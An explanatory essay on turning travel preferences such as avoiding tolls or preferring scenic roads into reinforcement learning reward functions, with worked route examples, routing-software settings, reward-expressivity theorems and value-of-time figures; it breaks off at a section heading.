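# Writing travel preferences such as avoiding tolls or preferring scenic roads as reward functions, and why it is hard

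## What does it mean to put a travel preference into a reward function?

People planning a route through a road network often have preferences about how they get to their destination, such as avoiding tolls, taking scenic roads or staying off the motorway. A computer can act on such a preference only after someone has turned it into numbers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trying actions and receiving scores, those numbers come from a reward function, a rule that scores each step the agent takes. The agent learns only from these scores, so any part of the preference that the reward function leaves out has no effect on the route.

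### A road map as a decision problem

The usual vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. On a road map, the state is the junction where the car stands, the action is the choice of a road out of it, and the new state is the junction at the far end. Steps can take different amounts of time, so one can be a two-minute street and the next half an hour of motorway. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as turning left at one junction and going straight on at another. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trip, and the agent tries to maximize it, or its average where traffic makes the times uncertain.

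What counts as an action is a choice. An exercise in the same chapter lists several options for driving: muscle twitches, use of the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, or the decision where to drive. The last is the natural level for travel preferences, because tolls and views depend on which roads the driver takes.

"Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, and that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Knowing the current junction is enough to add up minutes and tolls, but it is much less obvious that it is enough for every preference a traveller might have.

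The chapter gives the example of an agent that should escape a maze quickly and receives a reward of −1 for every time step before it does. A reward of −1 for every minute of travel likewise makes the fastest route the best one. The chapter also advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. "Avoid tolls" is hard to square with that advice because it can be either. Many travellers avoid toll roads to save money, but for someone who objects to them on principle, avoiding them is the goal itself, so the two would need different reward values.

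### Three roads and a $6 toll

Suppose a traveller can reach the same town by three routes. The toll motorway takes 30 minutes and costs $6. The free main road takes 42 minutes. The free coast road takes 55 minutes and includes 20 scenic kilometres, each driven in one minute. The traveller would rather not pay and enjoys a view, but would give up either for enough of something else. This makes them soft preferences, unlike a hard constraint, which must be met however bad the alternatives are.

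One way to write this down as a reward is:

reward = −(minutes) − *a* × (dollars of toll) + *b* × (scenic kilometres)

Minutes, dollars and scenic kilometres are the features, or measured properties of a road, and *a* and *b* are the weights on dollars and scenic kilometres. Because a minute has a weight of one, *a* is the number of extra minutes the traveller would drive to save a dollar, and *b* is the number of extra minutes they would drive for a scenic kilometre. The weight of a minute can be fixed at one because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the routes.

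Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5.

| Road | Minutes | Toll | Scenic km | Return | Return at *a* = 3, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll motorway | 30 | $6 | 0 | −30 − 6*a* | −48 |
| Main road | 42 | $0 | 0 | −42 | −42 |
| Coast road | 55 | $0 | 20 | −55 + 20*b* | −45 |

The main road wins. The coast road's figure shows how a return builds up step by step: 35 ordinary minutes contribute −35, and each scenic kilometre contributes −1 for the minute it takes and +0.5 for the view, which makes −10 over the twenty. With *b* at 0.7 instead, the coast road's return would be −41 and the agent would take it. (With *b* above 1, every scenic kilometre would earn more than it costs, and driving up and down the coast for ever would beat arriving.)

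Suppose the same $6 toll saves 60 minutes on a second trip. At *a* = 3 the toll still counts as 18 minutes. That is more than the 12 minutes the motorway saved on the first trip but less than 60, so the agent now takes the toll road and comes out ahead by the equivalent of 42 minutes. The same weight makes the agent avoid the toll on the first trip and pay it on the second, even though the traveller's attitude to money has not changed.

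A conventional route planner would reach the same answers with the signs reversed. It gives each road a cost, here minutes plus 3 × dollars minus 0.5 × scenic kilometres, adds the costs along each route and picks the smallest total. The main road wins with 42, against 45 for the coast road and 48 for the motorway. In the note on *Terminology* in his textbook on planning algorithms, LaValle treats the difference as one of custom. Machine learning mostly expresses decision problems as reward to maximise, and "cost-based learning" would also have worked as a name for the field. The two kinds of program do differ in what they know at the start, since the planner has the map and its travel times, while a learning agent may have to discover them by trial. The traveller's problem is the same with either, because a bad value of *a* makes both choose the wrong route.

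### The "avoid tolls" switch

Navigation apps mostly handle tolls with an on/off "avoid tolls" switch instead. When it is on, the software either removes toll roads from the map before searching for a route or keeps them and adds a penalty so large that it almost never chooses them.

Valhalla, an open-source route planner, offers both a toll penalty and a hard exclusion. A developer can set a toll booth penalty, in seconds, which affects how the planner compares routes but not the estimated travel time. The default is zero and the maximum is 43,200 seconds, or twelve hours. In the running example, with one booth on the motorway, *a* = 3 and a $6 toll give a penalty of 18 minutes, or 1,080 seconds. With that setting, the planner avoids the toll on the first trip and takes the toll road on the second. At the maximum, it would choose the route that takes an extra hour on the second trip, and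 would keep avoiding the booth until the detour approached twelve hours. The hard exclusion bars toll roads from the middle of the route, and the documentation warns that this may well leave the planner with no path.

On the first trip, these settings give the same route. Removing the motorway leaves the main road at −42 and the coast road at −45, so the traveller gets the main road, just as with the soft penalty. On the second trip, the settings give routes whose travel times differ by an hour.

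Consumer products fall at different points between the two extremes. Waze's *Avoid toll roads, ferries, and freeways* says the first route offered should be toll-free unless the only route is a toll route. RV LIFE's *What are the various route preferences?*, a help page for a motorhome trip planner, describes toll roads as a last resort. Both policies amount to a near-infinite *a*, and both would presumably make the traveller spend the extra hour. Google's setting is less strict. Google's *RouteModifiers*, a reference page for developers, describes a true-or-false setting that avoids toll roads "where reasonable", and Google's *Specify features to avoid* explains that a toll route may remain if the alternative makes the journey significantly longer. So Google's planner uses some exchange rate between tolls and time, but neither page gives a figure for "significantly", and developers have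 no field for setting one.

The research paper *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026) defines "avoid tolls" as minimising the toll while keeping travel time and distance within 5 per cent of a threshold, a definition based on a study of user feedback. If the threshold is the motorway's 30 minutes, the limit is 31.5 minutes. The main road takes 42, so a traveller who asked to avoid tolls would still get the toll motorway. Under Waze's rule, the same request leads to the main road. I would not call either reading wrong, because the same label covers two different preferences.

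Some software does let developers write the exchange rate themselves, though for other features. GraphHopper, another routing service, has a setting called distance influence, where a value of 100 means that each extra kilometre of detour must save 100 seconds. That is the same kind of number as *a*, with kilometres in place of dollars. For tolls, GraphHopper provides a multiplier on a road's weight in the search, and the toll attribute it lists for a road records which vehicles pay, not how much. According to Valhalla's documentation, the effect of a multiplier also grows with the length of the road. A multiplier would therefore add little to the weight of a short bridge, even one with a high toll.

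### Why the app does not ask

In their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth discuss why map applications do not usually ask users what cost they would like to optimise, which here would mean asking for *a* and *b*. The applications take a start and one or more destinations, sometimes with a choice about highways or tolls that modifies the graph (the network of junctions and roads the program searches). Yet a user may want a scenic route, one that avoids side streets as far as possible, or one that stays away from a relative's home. Their explanation is that such preferences are hard to acquire, and that people may not be able to put them, or the trade-offs between them, into words.

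The workaround they describe is to force the route by adding intermediate destinations, but the software still has to interpret these. A user who clicks on a town may want to drive along the road that passes it or to go to the exact spot under the cursor.

Poole and Mackworth add that once the preferences are known, the remaining task is a search problem, though one with a complicated cost function. This is true for the three roads above, but it assumes that everything the traveller wants can be expressed as a cost. That assumption deserves more suspicion than they give it.

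### An old complaint about driving

Such rewards are hard to write by hand, a familiar problem in machine learning, and a well-known account of it also concerns driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a highway driver balances: keeping a safe following distance, maintaining a reasonable speed, staying clear of the kerb and pedestrians, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function would need a weight for each. They wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify the reward for "driving well". In practice, engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right.

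They used the same mathematics as the running example, except that they also discounted later steps. They assumed that the true reward is a list of weights multiplied by a list of features. The value of a policy is then the same weights multiplied by the expected total of each feature under that policy. This is why three route totals were enough to compute the returns above, without going through the roads junction by junction.

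According to a footnote in the paper, the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as just "personal happiness", but hard to express as a function of the states the agent can observe. The same difficulty applies to scenic roads.

This evidence is testimony, not measurement, from two researchers who also drew on their work with robots and on conversations with engineers in industry. They were introducing a remedy, which was to learn the reward from the behaviour of a good driver. Arora and Doshi (2018) are more guarded in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write that a roughly specified reward is sufficient in many domains, while others take a great deal of trial and error or a delicate balance of conflicting attributes. The toll example shows both cases. If the only choice is between the toll road and the free main road, every *a* between 2 and 10 gives the same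 pair of decisions on the two trips, so a rough guess is enough. If the coast road is also an option, changing *b* from 0.5 to 0.7 is enough to alter the route.

Some recent work still relies on adjusting reward weights by hand. *Drive My Way* (2026), which adapts an automated driver to spoken or written style instructions, uses a weighted combination of safety, efficiency and comfort as its reward. The weights vary with the instruction and the traffic situation, but experts review and refine them before use. Soft preferences over neighbourhoods are also difficult to encode as fixed rules or explicit objectives, according to *Language-Grounded Multi-Agent Planning for Personalized and Fair Participatory Urban Sensing* (2026), which deals with routes for volunteers who collect data as they move around a city.

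Choosing weights is one difficulty, and it remains even when people can type their preferences. In an experiment in *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* (2025), a system built on language models turned written preferences into route costs. When the request put scenery first, the route's scenic cost fell from 9.42 to 4.22 (lower is better) and its toll cost rose from 1.70 to 7.25. The paper describes this as a successful trade-off. It may be, but the costs alone cannot show whether the traveller would have agreed with how the system weighed scenery against tolls.

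The running example leaves out three other difficulties. The first is form, because the reward adds up roads one at a time, while a wish such as "some coast, but not all day" concerns the whole trip. The second is measurement, because the table lists 20 scenic kilometres but there is no agreed way to measure them. The third is context, because the value *a* = 3 applies to one traveller on one day, and it might be close to zero for the same person if an employer were paying the toll.

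## Can every such preference be written as a reward?

The running example calculated each route's return by adding up the rewards for its individual roads. This works for minutes and tolls, because their totals don't depend on how the route is divided into roads. It causes problems for the scenic bonus, and for several preferences that travellers can state in a few words, no choice of *a* and *b* works.

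### The scenic loop

When *a* is above 2, the main road's return of −42 beats the toll motorway's, which leaves the main road and the coast road to compare. The coast road has the higher return once *b* exceeds 0.65. But if *b* exceeds 1, each scenic kilometre adds more reward than the minute spent driving it takes away, and an agent that is free to turn round never arrives. At *b* = 1.3, driving 20 kilometres out and 20 back adds 12 to the return, and so does every further lap, so there is no best route. A large reward for arriving does not help, since the agent can collect it after any number of laps.

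That leaves values of *b* between 0.65 and 1. Now suppose the coast road took 67 minutes instead of 55, with the extra 12 minutes on ordinary road. To beat the main road, *b* would have to exceed 1.25, but the agent drives in circles once *b* exceeds 1. At 1 or below, the bonus can at most cancel the time penalty for the scenic minutes, and the 47 ordinary minutes are already more than the main road's 42. So no value of *b* makes the agent drive along the coast once and then arrive, even though a traveller could easily want that (accepting up to 26 extra minutes for 20 kilometres of coast, for example).

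*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same trap with a runner in training. If the runner earns a reward for improving on the previous day's time and loses nothing for getting slower, the best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again. The paper cites a classic 1999 result that an extra reward guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged has to be a difference of potentials. This means that each place has a fixed score and a step earns the new score minus the old one, so gains and losses cancel around any loop. But a bonus of that form can't favour the coast road for its scenery, because all three roads start and end at the same places and would receive the same total bonus.

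The simplest of three other repairs is to forbid positive rewards. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) does this by keeping the reward of every road at or below zero. This removes the loop, but it also makes it impossible to get the 67-minute coast trip.

A designer could instead give the bonus only once for each stretch of road. At *b* = 1.3, the 67-minute coast road then has the highest return, −41. But the reward for a stretch now depends on whether the car has driven it before, so the agent has to remember which stretches it has used. With twenty one-kilometre stretches, there are more than a million possible records for each junction. The bonus also still encourages detours onto any scenic road the car has not yet driven. A ten-kilometre scenic circuit round a headland would add 3 to the return and ten minutes to the trip, even if the traveller had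 no interest in it.

Capping the bonus at 20 kilometres takes less memory, because the agent only needs to store a number from 0 to 20. However, that number does not show which kilometres the car drove. If the scenic stretch begins two minutes from the start, the agent can drive out, shuttle over the first scenic kilometre twenty times, come back and take the main road. This takes 66 minutes and gives a return of −40, which is higher than the −41 for driving along the coast.

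### Wishes about the road already driven

The last two repairs needed memory, and some preferences need it from the start. For example, a traveller may want to pay at most one toll on a trip with two legs, each offering a choice between the toll motorway (30 minutes, $6) and the main road (42 minutes, free). The traveller is happy to pay once to save 12 minutes but resents paying twice. The agent pays both tolls if *a* is below 2 and neither if *a* is above 2. At exactly 2, all four combinations tie.

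Giving the two booths separate weights does not solve this. The traveller prefers paying only on the first leg to paying nothing, so the motorway must have a higher reward than the main road on that leg. The same holds for the second leg. Paying twice must therefore have a higher total reward than paying nothing, which is the opposite of what the traveller wants. The designer could put a heavy penalty on the first booth only, and the agent would then pay exactly once, at the second. That produces one acceptable trip but ranks the others wrongly, and it fails when roadworks make the first motorway the one worth paying for.

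"At least half the trip scenic" needs more memory, because the agent must keep a running balance of scenic minutes minus ordinary minutes. The coast road has 20 scenic minutes out of 55, so it ends with a balance of −15 and fails. A reward of +1 for each scenic minute and −1 for each ordinary minute would compute the balance, but the traveller only wants it to reach zero, and an agent that maximises it would keep collecting scenic minutes forever. Even an agent that applies the rule exactly can satisfy it pointlessly by turning back for 8 kilometres of coast and driving them again, which makes 36 scenic minutes out of 71.

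### Arriving by nine with 95 per cent certainty

So far the travel times have been fixed. Now suppose the traveller leaves at ten past eight and the employer pays the toll, so *a* = 0. The main road always takes 42 minutes. The motorway takes 26 minutes on nine days out of ten and 66 on the tenth, which still averages 30. The agent maximises the average return, so it takes the motorway (−30 against −42) and is late one day in ten. A traveller who asked to arrive by nine with 95 per cent certainty would want the main road.

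The natural fix is a penalty of *L* minutes for arriving after nine. The state must then include a clock, since the destination is the same junction at 8:36 and at 9:16. The main road wins if 0.1 × *L* is more than the 12 minutes saved, so *L* must exceed 120. But a penalty lets enough saved time make up for a higher chance of lateness, whereas the traveller set a limit on that chance. Consider another motorway that also saves 12 minutes on average and makes the car late 4 per cent of the time. The traveller's rule allows it, so *L* must be below 300 for the motorway to win. A third motorway saves 30 minutes and makes the car late 6 per cent of the time. The rule forbids it, so *L* must be above 500, and no single penalty can meet both conditions.

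The rule also has the odd consequence that the traveller's best choice is now to toss a coin each morning between the first motorway and the main road. The traveller would then be late 5 per cent of the time, which the rule permits, and would average 36 minutes, which is quicker than always taking the main road. Few people who asked to be on time 95 per cent of the time would be content on a morning when the coin sent them to the motorway, so perhaps they never had such an exact figure in mind.

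### Never a toll if any free road exists

Here the traveller wants strict priority: tolls come first, and travel time only breaks ties. On a finite map with known travel times, a large enough finite weight reproduces this exactly. Suppose every sensible route takes less than ten hours and tolls come in multiples of ten cents. Two routes with different tolls then differ by at least ten cents. At *a* = 6,000, ten cents counts as much as 600 minutes, which is more than any possible difference in travel time. The agent therefore takes a toll road only when there is no free route, a case in which a hard exclusion would leave it with no route at all.

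The imitation works only on some maps. If a landslide leaves a free detour that takes eleven hours longer, the same agent pays ten cents to avoid it. Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that police close the main road and send everyone to the motorway, which has a $6 toll. The expected toll on the main road is then $0.0006, which at *a* = 6,000 counts as much as 3.6 minutes of travel. The coast road avoids this risk but takes 13 minutes longer, so the agent (leaving scenery aside) stays on the main road. Under strict priority it would take the coast road. Raising *a* to 30,000 corrects this case, but the agent stays on the main road again if the risk is one in 100,000.

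I suspect most travellers would prefer the weighted agent's choice. Someone who says "never" probably doesn't want a 13-minute detour to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of paying $6, in which case a large weight represents their preference better than the strict rule does.

Very large weights make it harder for an agent that learns returns by trial to compare routes. At *a* = 6,000, a $6 toll counts for 36,000 minutes. If every available route crosses the same toll bridge, the agent has to detect a 12-minute difference between two numbers of about that size, and an error of 0.1 per cent in either estimate is about 36 minutes.

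### A toll an hour ahead

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per minute, a toll one hour ahead counts for 0.99^60, or about 0.55, of its price. The $6 toll is counted as $3.28, although the driver will pay the full $6.

Discounting also shrinks the minutes, but not by the same amount. Suppose a $6 booth stands at the start of a three-hour motorway, and the free road takes four hours. At *a* = 3 the toll counts for 18 minutes and saves 60, so without discounting the agent pays. With discounting, the toll still counts for 18 minutes because it is charged immediately. The hour saved is minutes 181 to 240, which now count for between 0.16 and 0.09 of a minute each, or about 7.4 minutes in total, so the agent takes the free road. If the booth stood at the end of the motorway,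 the toll would count for about 3 minutes and the agent would pay it, even though the traveller expressed no preference about the booth's position.

Discounting does not prevent the scenic loop either. At *b* = 1.3, driving the coast forever has a discounted return of 0.3 ÷ 0.01 = 30, which is finite but still better than arriving.

For trips that end, the obvious remedy is not to discount. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines the return as a plain sum of rewards, and treats it as a warning sign when a reward function is published without its discount factor or time-step length. The time step matters because a discount applied once per junction would shrink a toll sixty junctions away as much as the same discount applied once per minute would shrink a toll sixty minutes away.

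### The reward hypothesis

The general claim behind these cases is called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hypothesis began as a way of organising thought about goals and does not really deserve to be called a dogma. Since Sutton's proposal, researchers have proved theorems about the hypothesis, and their results depend heavily on how they define a goal.

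In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to state a task, as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in a trip). For each, they proved that no Markov reward captures at least one combination of environment and task. They assumed a finite environment with a fixed discount factor, deterministic policies and a deterministic Markov reward, and they judged each policy by its return from the starting state. They did not consider how the reward affects the agent's learning speed.

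One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. Two policies do this, and any reward that makes both optimal also makes the other two policies optimal. This example closely resembles the two-toll trip. Another counterexample is the instruction to always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

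The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that every map contains one, although Abel and Ho's informal restatement reads that way. A map with a single road, for example, allows only one policy, so any reward will do. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random and not drawn from travel preferences, the figures give little indication of how often a real traveller would have this problem.

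For designers who know the map, the same paper gives an algorithm that takes any finite environment and any task of the three types and, in polynomial time, either produces a reward that works or reports that none exists. The designer must first spell out the task as policies or trajectories, which requires far more detail than "avoid tolls". The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A reward that suits one town may therefore be wrong in the next, even if the traveller's wish is the same.

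### Five conditions

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a preference must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The preferences are between probability distributions over finite histories, which for a traveller means gambles over whole trips. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the traveller always prefers the trips it produces. Under these assumptions, a Markov reward exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility, and the fifth is new. The discount factor may differ from one step to the next, between 0 and 1.

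| Axiom | What it requires of a traveller | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Can rank any two trips, or call them equally good | "I can't compare a view with an hour at home" |
| Transitivity | Has no circular preferences | Coast road over main road, main road over motorway, motorway over coast road |
| Independence | Keeps the same preference when the same third option is mixed into both choices | "By nine, with 95 per cent certainty" |
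| Continuity | Finds some gamble between the best and worst trips as good as the middling one | "Never a toll if any free road exists" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | When the same first step precedes two trips, the gap between them shrinks by a factor that depends only on that step | "At most one toll" |

The 95 per cent rule breaks independence because the traveller prefers the main road to the motorway, yet prefers a fair coin toss between the two to the main road alone. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for goals that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another. In the two-toll case, the traveller likes the second motorway if the first leg was free but dislikes it after paying one toll. No discount factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference in this way.

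With the first four axioms alone, a reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for a step is the change in the utility of the whole history. The fifth axiom is exactly the extra condition needed for the reward to depend only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues answer the counterexample with two states and two actions by pointing out that the task violates this axiom. They answer another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples by ruling out preferences between policies that produce identical trips. This seems fair, because no traveller cares what the car would have done at a junction it never reaches.

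A traveller can violate some of the axioms and still be reasonable. Circular preferences are hard to defend, but it makes sense to dislike a second toll more than the first. Completeness is also a lot to ask of people who, as Poole and Mackworth noted, may be unable to put their trade-offs into words. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

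### Only weighted sums

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved results that apply more directly to *a* and *b*. Suppose an agent has several rewards, such as one for minutes and one for tolls, and some rule ranks policies by their expected totals. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way, with the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. Strict priority is not a weighted sum, so a single Markov reward can't express it except in degenerate cases, such as when the two rewards always agree. Nor can it express "keep average tolls under $5, then go as fast as possible", unless every policy meets the limit or none does. Some compromise routes are also not the best choice under any set of weights.

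The theorem is consistent with the success of *a* = 6,000 on the finite map because it covers all policies, including those that choose at random. Such a policy can take the toll road with any probability, however small, so no finite weight is large enough for all of them. Skalse and Abate note that weights can approximate strict priority if the designer knows the largest achievable value of each reward.

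By their second theorem, if two Markov rewards rank every trajectory in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the returns differ only in scale and by a constant. A designer therefore cannot modify a reward for saving time so that it penalizes a second half-hour of delay more than the first while keeping the same ranking. Economists usually represent risk aversion with this kind of increasing penalty.

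"Every conceivable trajectory" includes those that the map makes impossible. Skalse and Abate concede that such a reward can exist when only the possible trajectories count, for example in an environment that branches like a tree. They object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail and that the reward would fail in other environments. This objection is weaker for a route planner, which has the map. But road networks are not trees, since a car can reach the same junction by several routes. The agent would have to remember its whole path to turn the network into a tree.

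The third result covers preferences that depend on what the car *could* do. "Never a toll if any free road exists" is an example when taken literally, because whether a toll deserves a penalty depends on the other roads. An ordinary reward can give the right ranking for any one map, but no single reward does so for every map unless the preference doesn't actually depend on the map.

How much these theorems matter depends on what counts as expressing a preference. Skalse and Abate show that if the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy based on the current state. The designer gives 0 for following the policy and −1 for every departure from it. This doesn't help the designer find the right route, because they must already know it to write the reward. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly,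 because, they argue, learning agents often end up with a policy that is good but not the best. A planner that reliably finds the best route on a known map doesn't need the full ranking, as the large toll weight shows. A learning agent, or a planner faced with closures and traffic, also needs the second-best and third-best routes in the right order.

### Putting the memory back

The usual answer to the memory problem is to enlarge the state. A reward only has to be Markov with respect to the information the agent has, so it can express "at most one toll" if the state includes the number of tolls already paid.

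*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a systematic way to do this. A reward machine is a small diagram of memory states used alongside the map. Events in the environment move the machine between memory states, and each state has its own reward function. In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the agent picks up the coffee. It gives a reward of 1 on delivery only if it is in that second state.

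For the two-toll trip the machine needs two memory states, "no toll yet" and "one toll paid". Each minute carries the same penalty in both. In the first state, a booth carries a penalty of 6*a* and moves the machine to the second, where any further booth carries a penalty of, say, 1,000 minutes. With *a* = 1, the return over the two legs is −78 for paying once, −84 for paying nothing and about −1,066 for paying twice, so the agent pays once, as the traveller wanted. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that when the state includes both the junction and the memory state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same returns. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives this as the main attraction, because standard learning algorithms work again.

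A larger problem is that the added memory multiplies the number of states. A toll flag doubles it. With a clock that runs from 0 to 120 minutes and a count of scenic kilometres from 0 to 20 as well, each junction becomes 5,082 states, and a map with 10,000 junctions has about 51 million. Toro Icarte and colleagues offset some of this growth by showing the machine to the agent, which can then use one drive along a road to learn what the same drive would have earned from other memory states. Bowling and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, where the reward depends on the full history, an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it at all.

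Some preferences also cannot be expressed by a finite reward machine. It can distinguish only those histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart, which excludes unlimited counting. It cannot express "at least half the trip scenic" when trips can be any length, because the running balance between scenic and other minutes has no bound. If no trip lasts more than 120 minutes, the balance takes one of 241 values and the machine works. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends the idea to machines that count. A classical machine also cannot represent random rewards because it outputs fixed numbers, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* points out. A toll that varied unpredictably would need the stochastic version.

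The machine also has to detect the right events. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes the environment Markov by giving the agent a perfect reward machine state. A perfect state is realistic for toll booths, because the map marks them. For scenery, a program must first decide whether the last kilometre was scenic, and a wrong decision stays in the machine's memory for the rest of the trip.

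Adding memory fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. With a clock, the agent can take lateness into account, but the clock does not turn a 95 per cent limit into a penalty, and recording past tolls does not make strict priority continuous. To express these preferences, the designer has to change the objective and keep some features out of the sum. Abel and Ho list constrained, risk-sensitive and lexicographic (strict-priority) goals among those that can express more than a Markov reward. They also cite 2025 work in which the agent tracks an accumulated total so that it can pursue goals such as keeping that total within a range. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several Markov rewards used together can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies. That result comes without an algorithm for checking its conditions, and a designer who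 sets separate limits on tolls, minutes and lateness still has to choose the limits.

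## How much should a toll or a scenic kilometre count?

When a weighted sum can express a preference, someone still has to choose the weights. A weight is an exchange rate. If a dollar of toll counts as much as *a* minutes of travel, an hour is worth 60/*a* dollars, or $20 at *a* = 3.

### Tie points

On the first trip, the motorway saves 12 minutes for a $6 toll, so it ties with the main road if a dollar counts as much as 2 minutes, which values time at $30 an hour. On the second trip, the same toll saves 60 minutes, so the routes tie at 10 minutes per dollar, or $6 an hour. Anyone who values their time at between $6 and $30 an hour therefore refuses the first toll and pays the second. A strict "avoid tolls" switch cannot express this preference because it treats both tolls alike.

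The scenic weight also has a tie point, at *b* = 0.65. At $20 an hour, the coast road's 13 extra minutes are worth $4.33, or about 22 cents per scenic kilometre.

Few people know their own *a*, but most can say whether they would pay $6 to save 12 minutes. If they would, *a* is below 2, and if they wouldn't, it is above 2. This is why some methods estimate weights from comparisons.

Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020) used an exchange rate of this kind in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, where each simulated driver learns with a cost of (1 − η) × time + η × toll. The weight η lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for drivers who care more about money. This is the running example in another notation, with *a* = η ÷ (1 − η). If time is in minutes and tolls are in dollars, *a* = 3 corresponds to η = 0.75. If time is in hours, the same traveller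 has an η just under 0.05, so η can't be interpreted without knowing the units. The toll a driver pays also depends on the η they report, and exaggerating it lowers the toll, so Ramos and colleagues added a check that penalises drivers whose route choices do not fit their reports.

### What an hour is worth

Governments need the same exchange rate to judge whether the time a new road saves is worth the money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, gives its grant applicants guidance on benefit-cost analysis (USDOT (2024) is a recent edition).

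Economists often estimate the rate from willingness to pay. They observe drivers choosing between a toll road and a free one, or ask people to choose between hypothetical trips, and look for the price at which people switch. If half the drivers on the first trip paid the toll, their median value of time would be $30 an hour. For working time, economists can instead use what an hour costs the employer, which is called the cost-savings approach. A UK government notice, *Forthcoming change updates to road freight values of travel time*, bases its values for freight carriers and their customers on willingness to pay, but recommends the cost-savings approach for vans on work trips that carry no freight.

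USDOT sets its values of travel time as percentages of hourly income. An early table in *VOT Guidance Revision 1* put local personal travel by road at 50 per cent of earnings, intercity personal travel at 70 per cent and business travel at 100 per cent. If the traveller's $20 an hour is for local personal travel, an hour of business travel would be worth $40 and *a* would fall to 1.5. The toll would then count as 9 minutes, and the same person would pay it on the first trip. *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) gives a range around each percentage so that analysts can test whether their conclusions depend on the exact figure.

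Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists current federal values of $21.80 per person-hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for intercity personal travel. These correspond to *a* = 2.75 and *a* = 2.13. At those rates, the 12 minutes saved on the first trip are worth $4.36 or $5.64, less than the $6 toll, while the hour saved on the second trip easily justifies its toll. Because the values are per person, a passenger changes the first decision. At $21.80 each, two people would save time worth $8.72, which is more than the toll.

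Agencies value travel time differently. Caltrans values an hour of a public transport passenger's time at $16.45 in its model, about a quarter below the federal figure for local travel, and notes that federal guidance doubles the value for time spent waiting. According to the State of Oregon's *Value of Travel Time for Vehicles*, national estimates start below $10 an hour, and the state's own figure varies with wages, the number of people in the vehicle and the share of driving done for work. At $10 an hour, *a* is 6 and the $6 toll counts as 36 minutes.

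These averages are meant for judging public projects and are a poor guide to any one driver. An app that valued everyone's time at $21.80 an hour would choose the wrong road on the first trip for drivers who value an hour at more than $30, and on the second trip for drivers who value it at less than $6.

They are even less help with *b*, since USDOT's categories are purpose, mode and distance, and none covers scenery. Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Transportation Cost and Benefit Analysis II* (2013) does distinguish clock time from perceived time, which reflects comfort and can differ greatly from clock time. This suggests interpreting *b* in terms of perceived time. Each scenic kilometre takes one minute, so at *b* = 0.5 it counts as half a minute of driving.

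### Disliking the toll itself

A driver may also object to tolls for reasons other than the price, such as having to stop at a booth, open an account or pay for a road that taxes have supposedly already covered. A value of time doesn't capture these objections, but a driver's choices can reveal them.

Suppose someone refuses a $1 toll that would save 12 minutes, yet pays $6 to save 60. The refusal implies that a dollar counts for more than 12 minutes, but the payment implies less than 10, so no value of *a* fits both choices. Adding a fixed penalty for each toll paid, on top of the price, can fit both. With *a* = 3 and a penalty of 10 minutes, the $1 toll counts as 13 minutes and the $6 toll as 28. Valhalla's booth penalty has this form, and 600 seconds would be the right setting for this driver if the price were a separate term.

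But the driver might have been in more of a hurry the second time, so a designer would need several choices from similar trips before adding the penalty. The designer would also need data on the planner's future users to estimate how many have such an aversion and how strong it is.

### An audit of nineteen driving papers

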